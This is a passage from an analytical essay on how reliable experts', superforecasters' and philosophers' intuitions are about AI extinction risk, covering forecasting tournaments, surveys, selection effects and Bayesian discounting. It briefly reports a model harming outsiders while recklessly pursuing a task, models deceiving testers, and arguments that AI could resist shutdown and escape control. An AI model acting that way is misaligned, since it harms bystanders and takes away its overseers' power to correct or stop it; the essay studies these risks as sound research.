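People who work on a technology may generally expect it to advance quickly, which would have helped the AI experts in these years whether or not they had any special insight. Their accuracy therefore may not show that their intuitions about AI are better, or that their 3% deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Domain experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million.

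There is also a problem with using any of these scores to judge the extinction estimates. An estimate of extinction from powerful AI has two factors:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction, if there is powerful AI).

Benchmark scores and medals bear on the first factor. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about mathematics should raise their estimate of that factor, but can keep the second at one in a thousand without contradiction. The institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, and the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

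Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group's estimate was better. The superforecasters' median implied a 99.62% chance of surviving AI, and the experts' median implied 97%. Someone who had considered both estimates equally credible could then raise their confidence in the superforecasters' estimate only from 50% to 50.7%. Better evidence could come from finding that people who forecast accurately over several years share a view about extinction. The institute plans to check this when more questions resolve in 2030.

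### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, for what it calls an adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. The institute found them through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

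A sceptical group and a concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

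Misunderstanding cannot explain much of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about how capable AI will become cannot explain much of it either. The sceptics' median probability of AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Under the two-factor formula, replacing the sceptics' 90% with certainty would raise their risk estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Faster progress could still increase the risk by giving society less time to prepare, but most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do.

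The groups also looked for near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each side, the institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 5%, to about 21.5 points.

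The 5% figure is an average over possible answers, and it hides the chance of a larger shift. In the institute's illustration, a sceptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming discovery, which would raise the estimate to 3.4%. Its absence would lower the estimate to 0.4%. A concerned person starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If both things happened, the two people would end up fairly close together. But each considers their own surprise unlikely, and people who expected a coming test to change their minds in a particular direction should have changed them already. The 5% therefore reflects how little mind-changing evidence each side expects to receive, and such evidence could still move them if it arrived.

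The sceptics wanted to see AI do dangerous things, and theoretical arguments did not persuade them much. The Mythos 5 incident is the sort of demonstration they had in mind, though it showed recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task rather than the power-seeking that would have worried them most. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research.

These preferences rested on two different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. This is close to the second species argument. Eight weeks of informed criticism barely changed either group's starting point. Neither group had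 much experience of machines more intelligent than humans that could show them which comparison to trust.

Over longer periods the groups were much closer. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Both groups expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics in 2450 and the concerned group in 2045. So these sceptics did not find the danger absurd, and many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high.

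### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has since shown that forecasters do respond to feedback about AI progress. In spring 2026, members repeated a 2025 forecast of AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale whose top level was an impact comparable to the rise of humans. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been further behind in the tournament, have nearly caught up. They now expect artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than the experts do. If it arrives this century, their median date is 2047, and the experts' is 2050.

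Experts got some feedback almost immediately. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could handle 3.1-hour tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the next wave, from May and June, which covered harm. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is rapid, the figure is 10%. These figures aren't comparable with the tournament's medians, because such a catastrophe could leave billions of people alive. But the experts' estimates of the danger do depend on how capable AI becomes, as they should if the experts are responding to evidence.

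Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about AI disasters short of extinction. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. They may therefore have given low estimates of extinction risk in 2022 because they think it is very hard to kill everyone, rather than because they believe technology is generally safe.

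People who have made AI risk their career give much higher figures. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but considered disempowerment a significant possibility.

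In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 which one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys which ask researchers for probabilities of disaster wrongly treat them as having a special ability to predict the future. That criticism agrees with Kahneman and Klein. However, the 3% figure is not evidence that researchers think extinction very unlikely, because someone can believe the chance of it is 5% and still worry most about something that is already happening.

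### Selection or learning

The summit's attendees know more about AI risk than most people, and they are more worried about it. Studying the subject may have made them worried, or they may have been worried before they studied it.

Most people in AI safety could be worried about AI because worried people are more likely to enter the field, even if studying AI changes nobody's mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machine learning students find AI frightening. If 30% of those students and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 30 frightened people and nine who are not, so more than three quarters of the recruits were worried before they joined.

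Something like this may have influenced the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%), and those who stayed may have had unusual views.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts is the most direct attempt to relate experts' worry about AI to their knowledge of AI safety. He asked how well they knew several ideas from the field, including instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The survey found a similar pattern for scalable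 oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of experts familiar with it agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That is plausible for someone who has never considered that an AI might resist being switched off. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and views on whether AI risk is overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those views. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship that supported Field's work, so the survey may partly have measured membership of a community.

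Field also randomly assigned his participants one of four short texts to read. One, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, explained the risk directly, while another was a magazine article that did not mention it. Worry rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts did not differ clearly in their effects. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for years of study.

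The adversarial collaboration is a tougher test of the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and understood the case for danger, but barely changed their minds. Unfamiliarity is therefore not a good explanation of these sceptics' view, though they may have been harder to persuade than most people because the institute chose them for their disagreement.

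Selection probably explains a substantial part of why safety researchers worry more about AI than other people do, though no study has measured how much. A study could measure this by asking students about AI risk before they choose a career and again several years later, including students who go into other fields. If the future safety researchers were already as worried at the start as they were later, what they learned in between would have added little to their worry.

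Even a large selection effect would not show that safety researchers are wrong. A doctor may have chosen cancer medicine because of a frightening childhood experience and still become an excellent judge of tumours, because patients' outcomes correct the doctor's mistakes. Selection matters most where nothing corrects the attitudes people brought with them. It also works in the other direction, since engineers who think the danger is silly are more likely to spend their careers making AI more powerful. Working among people who agree with them can make that opinion look like professional judgment.

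### Skill at part of the job

A researcher who has followed dozens of benchmarks and seen how past forecasts turned out may have intuitions about next year's scores that deserve some trust. So may a researcher who has run thousands of tests and feels that a particular model is about to ignore an instruction. Both can write down their hunches and check them soon afterwards. Researchers may need to keep renewing these skills, since new models replace old ones within months. Anthropic's own tests also failed to predict the Mythos 5 incident, which suggests that researchers' intuitions may also fail in unfamiliar situations. But for familiar models and tasks, these intuitions have a kind of support that philosophers' intuitions about cases lack.

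Experts' intuitions become less reliable when they extend them beyond their experience. An engineer who has shut down misbehaving programs for twenty years has good reason to expect that she can shut down the next one. But in Field's survey, 35% of experts agreed that people can *always* shut an AI system down, a claim that includes future systems that might be able to prevent it. A safety researcher who has seen many models deceive their testers can make the opposite mistake by treating a well-founded intuition about deception in tests as an intuition about human extinction. Kahneman and Klein warn that both professionals and outside observers find it hard to tell where real expertise stops.

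Superforecasters', engineers' and safety researchers' intuitions about takeover and extinction do not meet the conditions for reliable expert intuition. The restrictionist challenge therefore applies to them much as it does to an ordinary person's. Experts still know far more about how AI systems work and can use that knowledge in arguments that others can check, but they have had no practice at sensing which of those arguments correctly predict catastrophe.

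## What the challenge does to arguments that start or end with an intuition

If experts' intuitions about AI takeover deserve little trust, anyone judging how dangerous AI is has to rely more on arguments. The mischaracterization objection, made by the philosophers Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen, is that philosophers have relied on arguments all along and that experimental philosophers have been attacking a method hardly anyone uses.

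### Whether philosophers rest their verdicts on intuition

Deutsch and Cappelen base the objection on a close reading of famous texts. In Gettier's second case, Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford but none about where Brown is. In fact Jones is driving a rented car, and Brown is in Barcelona "by the sheerest coincidence". Horvath treats that phrase as a short argument that Smith lacks knowledge, because his belief is true by luck and a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

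Cappelen's *X-Phi without Intuitions?* gives a longer example from the philosopher Stewart Cohen. Mary and John have an important meeting at the Chicago airport and want to know whether a flight stops there. A passenger looks at his itinerary and says he knows that it does. Mary and John worry about a misprint, agree that he doesn't really know, and decide to ask the airline. To work out who is right, Cohen asks what would follow if the passenger did know. Mary and John would then know too, since they have heard what the itinerary says, so they should be able to say that they know the plane stops in Chicago but still need to check. Cohen finds that hard to make sense of. He then considers other answers and reaches his conclusion tentatively.

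If philosophers usually work like this, they learn little from a survey of quick reactions. Cappelen spent years developing a view about the nature of truth. He says it would not help him to learn that 8.2% more students in Hong Kong than in New Jersey shared it, because the students would not have engaged with his reasons. He also rejects the expertise defense, because philosophers don't train to give better answers to questionnaires.

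In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Machery agrees that philosophers do not use intuitions, if that means a special kind of mental state. In his view, they judge imaginary situations just as they judge events in a newspaper or a novel. But the experiments tested those judgments, so he thinks the challenge still applies even if we don't call them intuitions. In *The intuitive is a red herring* (2017), David Colaço and Machery also criticise Deutsch's claim that philosophers present arguments for their verdicts.

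Nobody has reviewed enough of the literature to say how often philosophers argue for their verdicts. Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, denies only that relying on intuitions is *characteristic* of philosophers, so a few exceptions would not refute him. Horvath names two, Laurence BonJour and Frances Kamm, who openly appeal to intuition, and suspects that philosophers' practice is mixed. Andow (2021) argues that several features of philosophical practice are easier to explain if philosophers use intuitions as evidence.

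The harder question for Cappelen is what the reasons themselves rest on. Cohen's argument depends on how a sentence sounds to him. Gettier's depends on the principle that lucky true beliefs are not knowledge, and someone might accept that principle only because of cases like Smith's. Schwitzgebel, in the blog post *intuitions philosophy and experiment* (2012), says that if "intuition" is defined broadly, all thinking depends on it. Horvath replies that a chain of reasons may end in general principles instead of verdicts about cases, and that experimenters have hardly tested intuitions about principles. That is mostly true, though Schwitzgebel and Cushman did test philosophers' acceptance of the doctrine of double effect. The large order effect they found did not reappear in the bigger experiment.

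If arguments had no influence on people's verdicts about cases, philosophers' stated reasons for their own verdicts would look like rationalisations. In 2017 Wysocki gave people arguments for and against the claim that the person in a stopped-clock Gettier case has knowledge, and neither argument had a significant effect on their verdicts. Horvath and Wiegmann replicated this result, but noticed that the argument for knowledge was bad because it appealed only to the belief's usefulness. When they used better arguments, people's verdicts changed. So people can respond to reasons about cases, though the experiment doesn't show that reasons produced the philosophers' own verdicts.

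Weinberg has proposed, as a compromise, that philosophers do give reasons but are sometimes more confident than those reasons justify, and assume that something else justifies the extra confidence. Cappelen objects that experimenters would have to say what else justifies it and show that survey participants rely on it too.

That demand is fair, and it is easier to meet for AI than for philosophy. Cappelen and two other philosophers set out the two-premise argument for AI risk, and the probabilities they give their survival stories are the same kind of judgment that AI researchers make in surveys, where the form of the question measurably affects the answers. Much of the public debate also consists of remarks like Andrew Ng's about overpopulation on Mars, which are very unlike Cohen's patient discussion of the airport case. Cappelen allows that bias might affect such quick, informal reflections,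 though he wants evidence that it does.

### Which premises about AI have other support

To find out how much an argument depends on intuition, one can ask whether each premise has support that would persuade someone who did not already find the premise obvious. Swoboda and colleagues break the usual argument that AI could escape human control into five steps, which makes it easier to check.

| Step | Support that does not come from intuition | What people still have to judge by how it seems |
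|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do | Models have harmed outsiders while pursuing an assigned task, as Claude Mythos 5 did | Whether the problem will last as methods improve |
| Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and gather resources | An argument: a system that has stopped running cannot achieve its goal | Whether AIs will pursue goals persistently enough for this to matter |
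| AI that improves itself could soon far surpass humans | AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected in 2022 | Whether each improvement will make the next one easier |
| A misaligned AI would resist correction | This follows from the second step, if the AI understands what correction would do | The same as for the second step |
| Humans could not regain control | Historical comparisons, such as the large animals that died out when humans arrived | Whether those comparisons fit |

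The argument also assumes that somebody will build such systems. Economic incentives are good evidence for this, and anyone can check them. Swoboda and colleagues cite a report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Incentives may also reduce the danger, since customers don't want products that disobey them, but only from failures that companies notice in time.

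Historical analogies are harder to assess. We can establish without intuition that large animals died out, or that people wrongly predicted disasters from earlier technologies. But the record does not show whether superhuman AI is more like a new species or a new technology, and people tend to choose whichever comparison seems natural to them. An analogy can therefore look like independent evidence even when people have chosen it by intuition.

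The support is strongest for claims about how AI systems already behave and weakest for the argument's last step, where a doubter would find little besides analogies.

People could also cause a disaster by deliberately using AI to make weapons, and the case for this risk depends less on guesses about unfamiliar minds. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, in which an AI system designed to find medicines generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. This is good evidence that AI could help someone kill a great many people, but much weaker evidence that someone could kill everyone.

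The sceptics' premises have the same pattern of good evidence nearby and little evidence further away:

- **A superintelligent system would care about human values.** The good behavior of today's models may be due to their training, so the claim that intelligence would be enough has little support apart from seeming plausible.
- **People can always switch an AI off.** Experience with ordinary software supports this, but not for systems that can anticipate the attempt.
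- **Killing everyone is extremely hard.** People live almost everywhere and have survived plagues and world wars. None of those threats could plan ahead or look for survivors.

The Distraction Argument, a popular sceptical argument, doesn't rely on intuitions about extinction. It holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms such as misinformation and biased systems, partly by encouraging hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think ChatGPT more plausibly caused both. Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is about what people should discuss, and the chance of extinction could still be high or low.

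### One standard for both intuitions

The restrictionist challenge is easy to use selectively. A sceptic can cite the 1-in-*X* survey to dismiss a worried person's estimate of 2%, and a worried person can cite it to dismiss a sceptic's 1 in 30 million. Because the survey puts both estimates in doubt, neither person can fairly use it against only the other's. The objection that superhuman AI is too far from ordinary experience for intuition to handle also applies to both estimates.

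Applying the same standard to both intuitions can still produce different results if researchers find more problems with one than with the other. So far, they have tested the two in different ways.

Myers and Everett consistently found that people expect a smarter machine to be more moral as well. This expectation is the best-tested source of reassurance, and the finding is a specific reason to distrust anyone who feels safe because superintelligence sounds wise. That reason doesn't apply to sceptics who doubt that AI will become so capable, or who think humanity is hard to wipe out.

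Researchers have tested the sense of danger mostly by presenting people with arguments for it, as they did at Harvard. No one has published a separate test of the gorilla comparison, which may influence many people who worry about AI.

The sense of absurdity has been studied even less. Surveys collect probability estimates, and a person can think something very unlikely without finding it ridiculous. Researchers could ask some people whether it is absurd to think that "robots" will kill everyone, and ask others the same about "AI systems". If many more people called the claim about robots absurd, that would suggest that some of the ridicule comes from films. Until someone runs such tests, sceptics cannot cite the lack of evidence against their intuition as a sign that it is stable.

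### What a discounted intuition is worth

An intuition can be partly unreliable and still be some evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of having the intuition if the danger is real, divided by the chance of having it if it is not. The numbers below are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

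Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that smarter-than-human machines would cause a catastrophe. She then imagines such machines, and they strike her as dangerous. Suppose she had a 90% chance of reacting this way if they would cause a catastrophe and a 30% chance if they would not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9 and her estimate rises to 25%.

Now suppose she learns that framing fixes half of all such verdicts, and that it produces the sense of danger 60% of the time whatever the truth. The two chances become

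- if the danger is real: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75
- if it is not: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45

The ratio falls to 0.75/0.45 = 5/3. Her odds are now 5 to 27, which is about 16%.

Her estimate has dropped from 25% to 16%, but it is still above the 10% she started with. Even if framing determined every verdict, the ratio would be 1 and her estimate would return to 10%. It would fall below 10% only if the sense of danger were more common when machines are safe than when they are dangerous, which is a much stranger claim that the experiments do not support.

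Learning about framing should make the worried person less worried, but it should have the opposite effect on someone who also starts at 10% and does not find the machines dangerous. Without framing, the ratio for that reaction is 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and the estimate falls to 1.6%. With framing, the ratio is 0.25/0.55, or 5/11, and the estimate falls only to 4.8%.

Framing also limits how strong an intuition can be as evidence. Suppose the verdicts that framing does not fix are always right. If framing fixes half of all verdicts and produces the intuition in question 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The table shows this limit when framing fixes a smaller share of verdicts, and how far the intuition could then move someone who starts at a probability of 10%.

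| Verdicts fixed by framing | Highest possible ratio | Most a sense of danger can raise 10% to | Least a sense of absurdity can lower 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 23% | 4% |
| 10% | 16 | 64% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 166 | 95% | 0.07% |

The challenge most weakens arguments for extreme estimates. Even if framing determines only one verdict in a hundred, a sense that the risk is absurd cannot justify lowering an estimate from 10% to below about 1 in 1,500, let alone to 1 in 30 million. Someone who is nearly certain of doom has the same problem. The challenge affects an estimate of around 10% much less, because that estimate doesn't require intuition to be as reliable.

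### The Moorean reply

*Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism* (Jaquet 2023) treats a Moorean shift as a question of whether an argument's premises, taken together, are more plausible than the denial of its conclusion.

A discount can change the result of that comparison. Suppose a sceptic, judging only by the arguments, thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will become extremely powerful and an 80% chance that it will destroy humanity if it does. That makes the chance of doom 64%, but the sceptic finds this conclusion absurd. If framing determines 1% of such verdicts, the sense of absurdity could in principle lower the estimate to about 1%, and the sceptic could reasonably conclude that one of the premises is probably false. If framing determines half of them, the estimate cannot fall below 40%, so the sceptic should be unsure about the argument rather than dismiss it.

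A Moorean can use the same argument against the restrictionists if she is more certain that extinction from AI is absurd than that all the restrictionists' premises are true. This is a reasonable response to some versions of the challenge. If a general principle about evidence implied that people should not trust their eyes, most people would be right to reject it.

The reply is weaker against evidence about the intuition itself. A person who answers such evidence by noting how certain the intuition feels is relying on the feeling whose reliability is in question. Jaquet uses this kind of evidence against people who are sure that human interests count for more than similar animal interests. He argues that cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes) and loyalty to one's own group shape this belief. If so, the belief's great plausibility needs explaining, and its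 defenders cannot simply count that plausibility as evidence.

Moorean shifts also seem strongest when abstract philosophy conflicts with common sense, as when a sceptic denies that anyone knows they have hands. Susanna Rinard disputes their strength even in those cases in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, and Jaquet points out that people once considered it common sense that the earth was flat and that slavery was acceptable. The case for AI risk is less abstract and relies on ordinary claims, such as that companies compete and that someone with a goal will avoid being stopped. Someone who rejects its conclusion this way is setting one part of common sense against another.

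A sceptic can still be confident for other reasons. Someone who has studied how hard it is to kill everyone, or how often forecasts of disaster fail, may reach a low estimate of the risk without relying on a sense of absurdity, and so doesn't need a Moorean shift.

### The charge of self-defeat

The other reply is that the challenge itself relies on intuitions. Dixon argues this in detail against Machery's premise that unreliable judgments are "severely deficient from an epistemic point of view". Machery illustrates the premise by saying that nobody should choose what to believe by tossing a coin. Dixon answers with the example of a singer who is trying to acquire perfect pitch and names 45% of notes correctly, which is an impressive ability even though her judgments are unreliable.

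Dixon also cites experiments by John Turri. In one, Alvin, who is very bad at remembering directions, correctly turns right on his way to a pharmacy, and 77% of readers said that he *knew* he should turn right. If surveys of ordinary people are a good guide, unreliable memory can produce knowledge. Machery cannot easily reject this survey without casting doubt on the ones he relies on.

These are real difficulties for a sweeping argument about philosophical method. The challenge to estimates of AI risk rests only on the claim that people should not be confident in either of two incompatible answers from the same source until they have a reason to prefer one. That claim doesn't require a theory of knowledge.

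Both an argument and an intuition support that claim. Someone who accepts both 2% and 1 in 30 million as the probability of an event that people can bet on should be willing to pay $2 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, and then to sell the ticket for a tiny fraction of a cent. That person loses almost $2 whether or not the event happens. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but the two probabilities conflict there in the same way.

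The judgment that a factor is irrelevant can also rest on an argument, as it does for answer formats. But a restrictionist who merely feels that age or profession is irrelevant is relying on an intuition, and so can be accused of self-defeat.

Dixon doubts that even a limited challenge avoids the problem. If one does, he thinks it shows only what Ernest Sosa has long accepted, that philosophers "have to be careful in how we use intuitions". That would disappoint philosophers who hoped to overturn their subject, but it still matters for AI, because people often estimate the danger without much care.

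### How to use an intuition carefully

To test whether an intuition about AI depends on its framing, a person can start by restating the chance of extinction by 2100 as the chance of survival, as a "1 in *X*" figure, or as a comparison with a familiar event.

A less obvious check is to reverse the starting point. Dixon describes a study by Felipe de Brigard about the experience machine. People generally don't want to enter the machine, which many philosophers take to show that they value reality over pleasant illusions. But people who imagine that they are already in the machine don't want to leave it either. People may just prefer to stay where they are. Someone who thinks it would be terrible for machines to run the world could similarly imagine that machines have run it for two centuries and that people are thriving. If taking back control then seems reckless, part of the original reaction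 may have been a preference for the status quo.

It is better to give different versions of a case to different people, since someone who sees several versions tends to make their answers match. Asking many people about the same version is less useful than it looks, because the shared wording may be the only reason they agree.

Probably only some verdicts will stay the same when a case is described differently. If smarter-than-human machines seem to call for caution under every description, but the percentage people put on the risk changes each time, it makes sense to keep the judgment about caution and stop quoting the percentage.

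Horvath recommends that philosophers almost always argue for their verdicts, because other people can answer a reason but can only share or not share an intuition. Cohen's treatment of the airport case is a good model. Suppose it seems obvious that people could switch off a dangerous AI. Following Cohen, we would ask what else must be true for them to succeed. Someone must notice the danger in time, the people in charge must agree to act, and no copy of the system can be running elsewhere. A critic can look for evidence on each condition, and the person who found the claim obvious may discover which conditions they had taken for granted.

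Horvath thinks authors should say when a verdict rests on intuition alone because no argument is available. People who publish estimates of AI risk could do the same by giving two numbers. The woman in the example would report about 16% with her sense of danger and 10% without it, so that readers who don't share the feeling could use the second.
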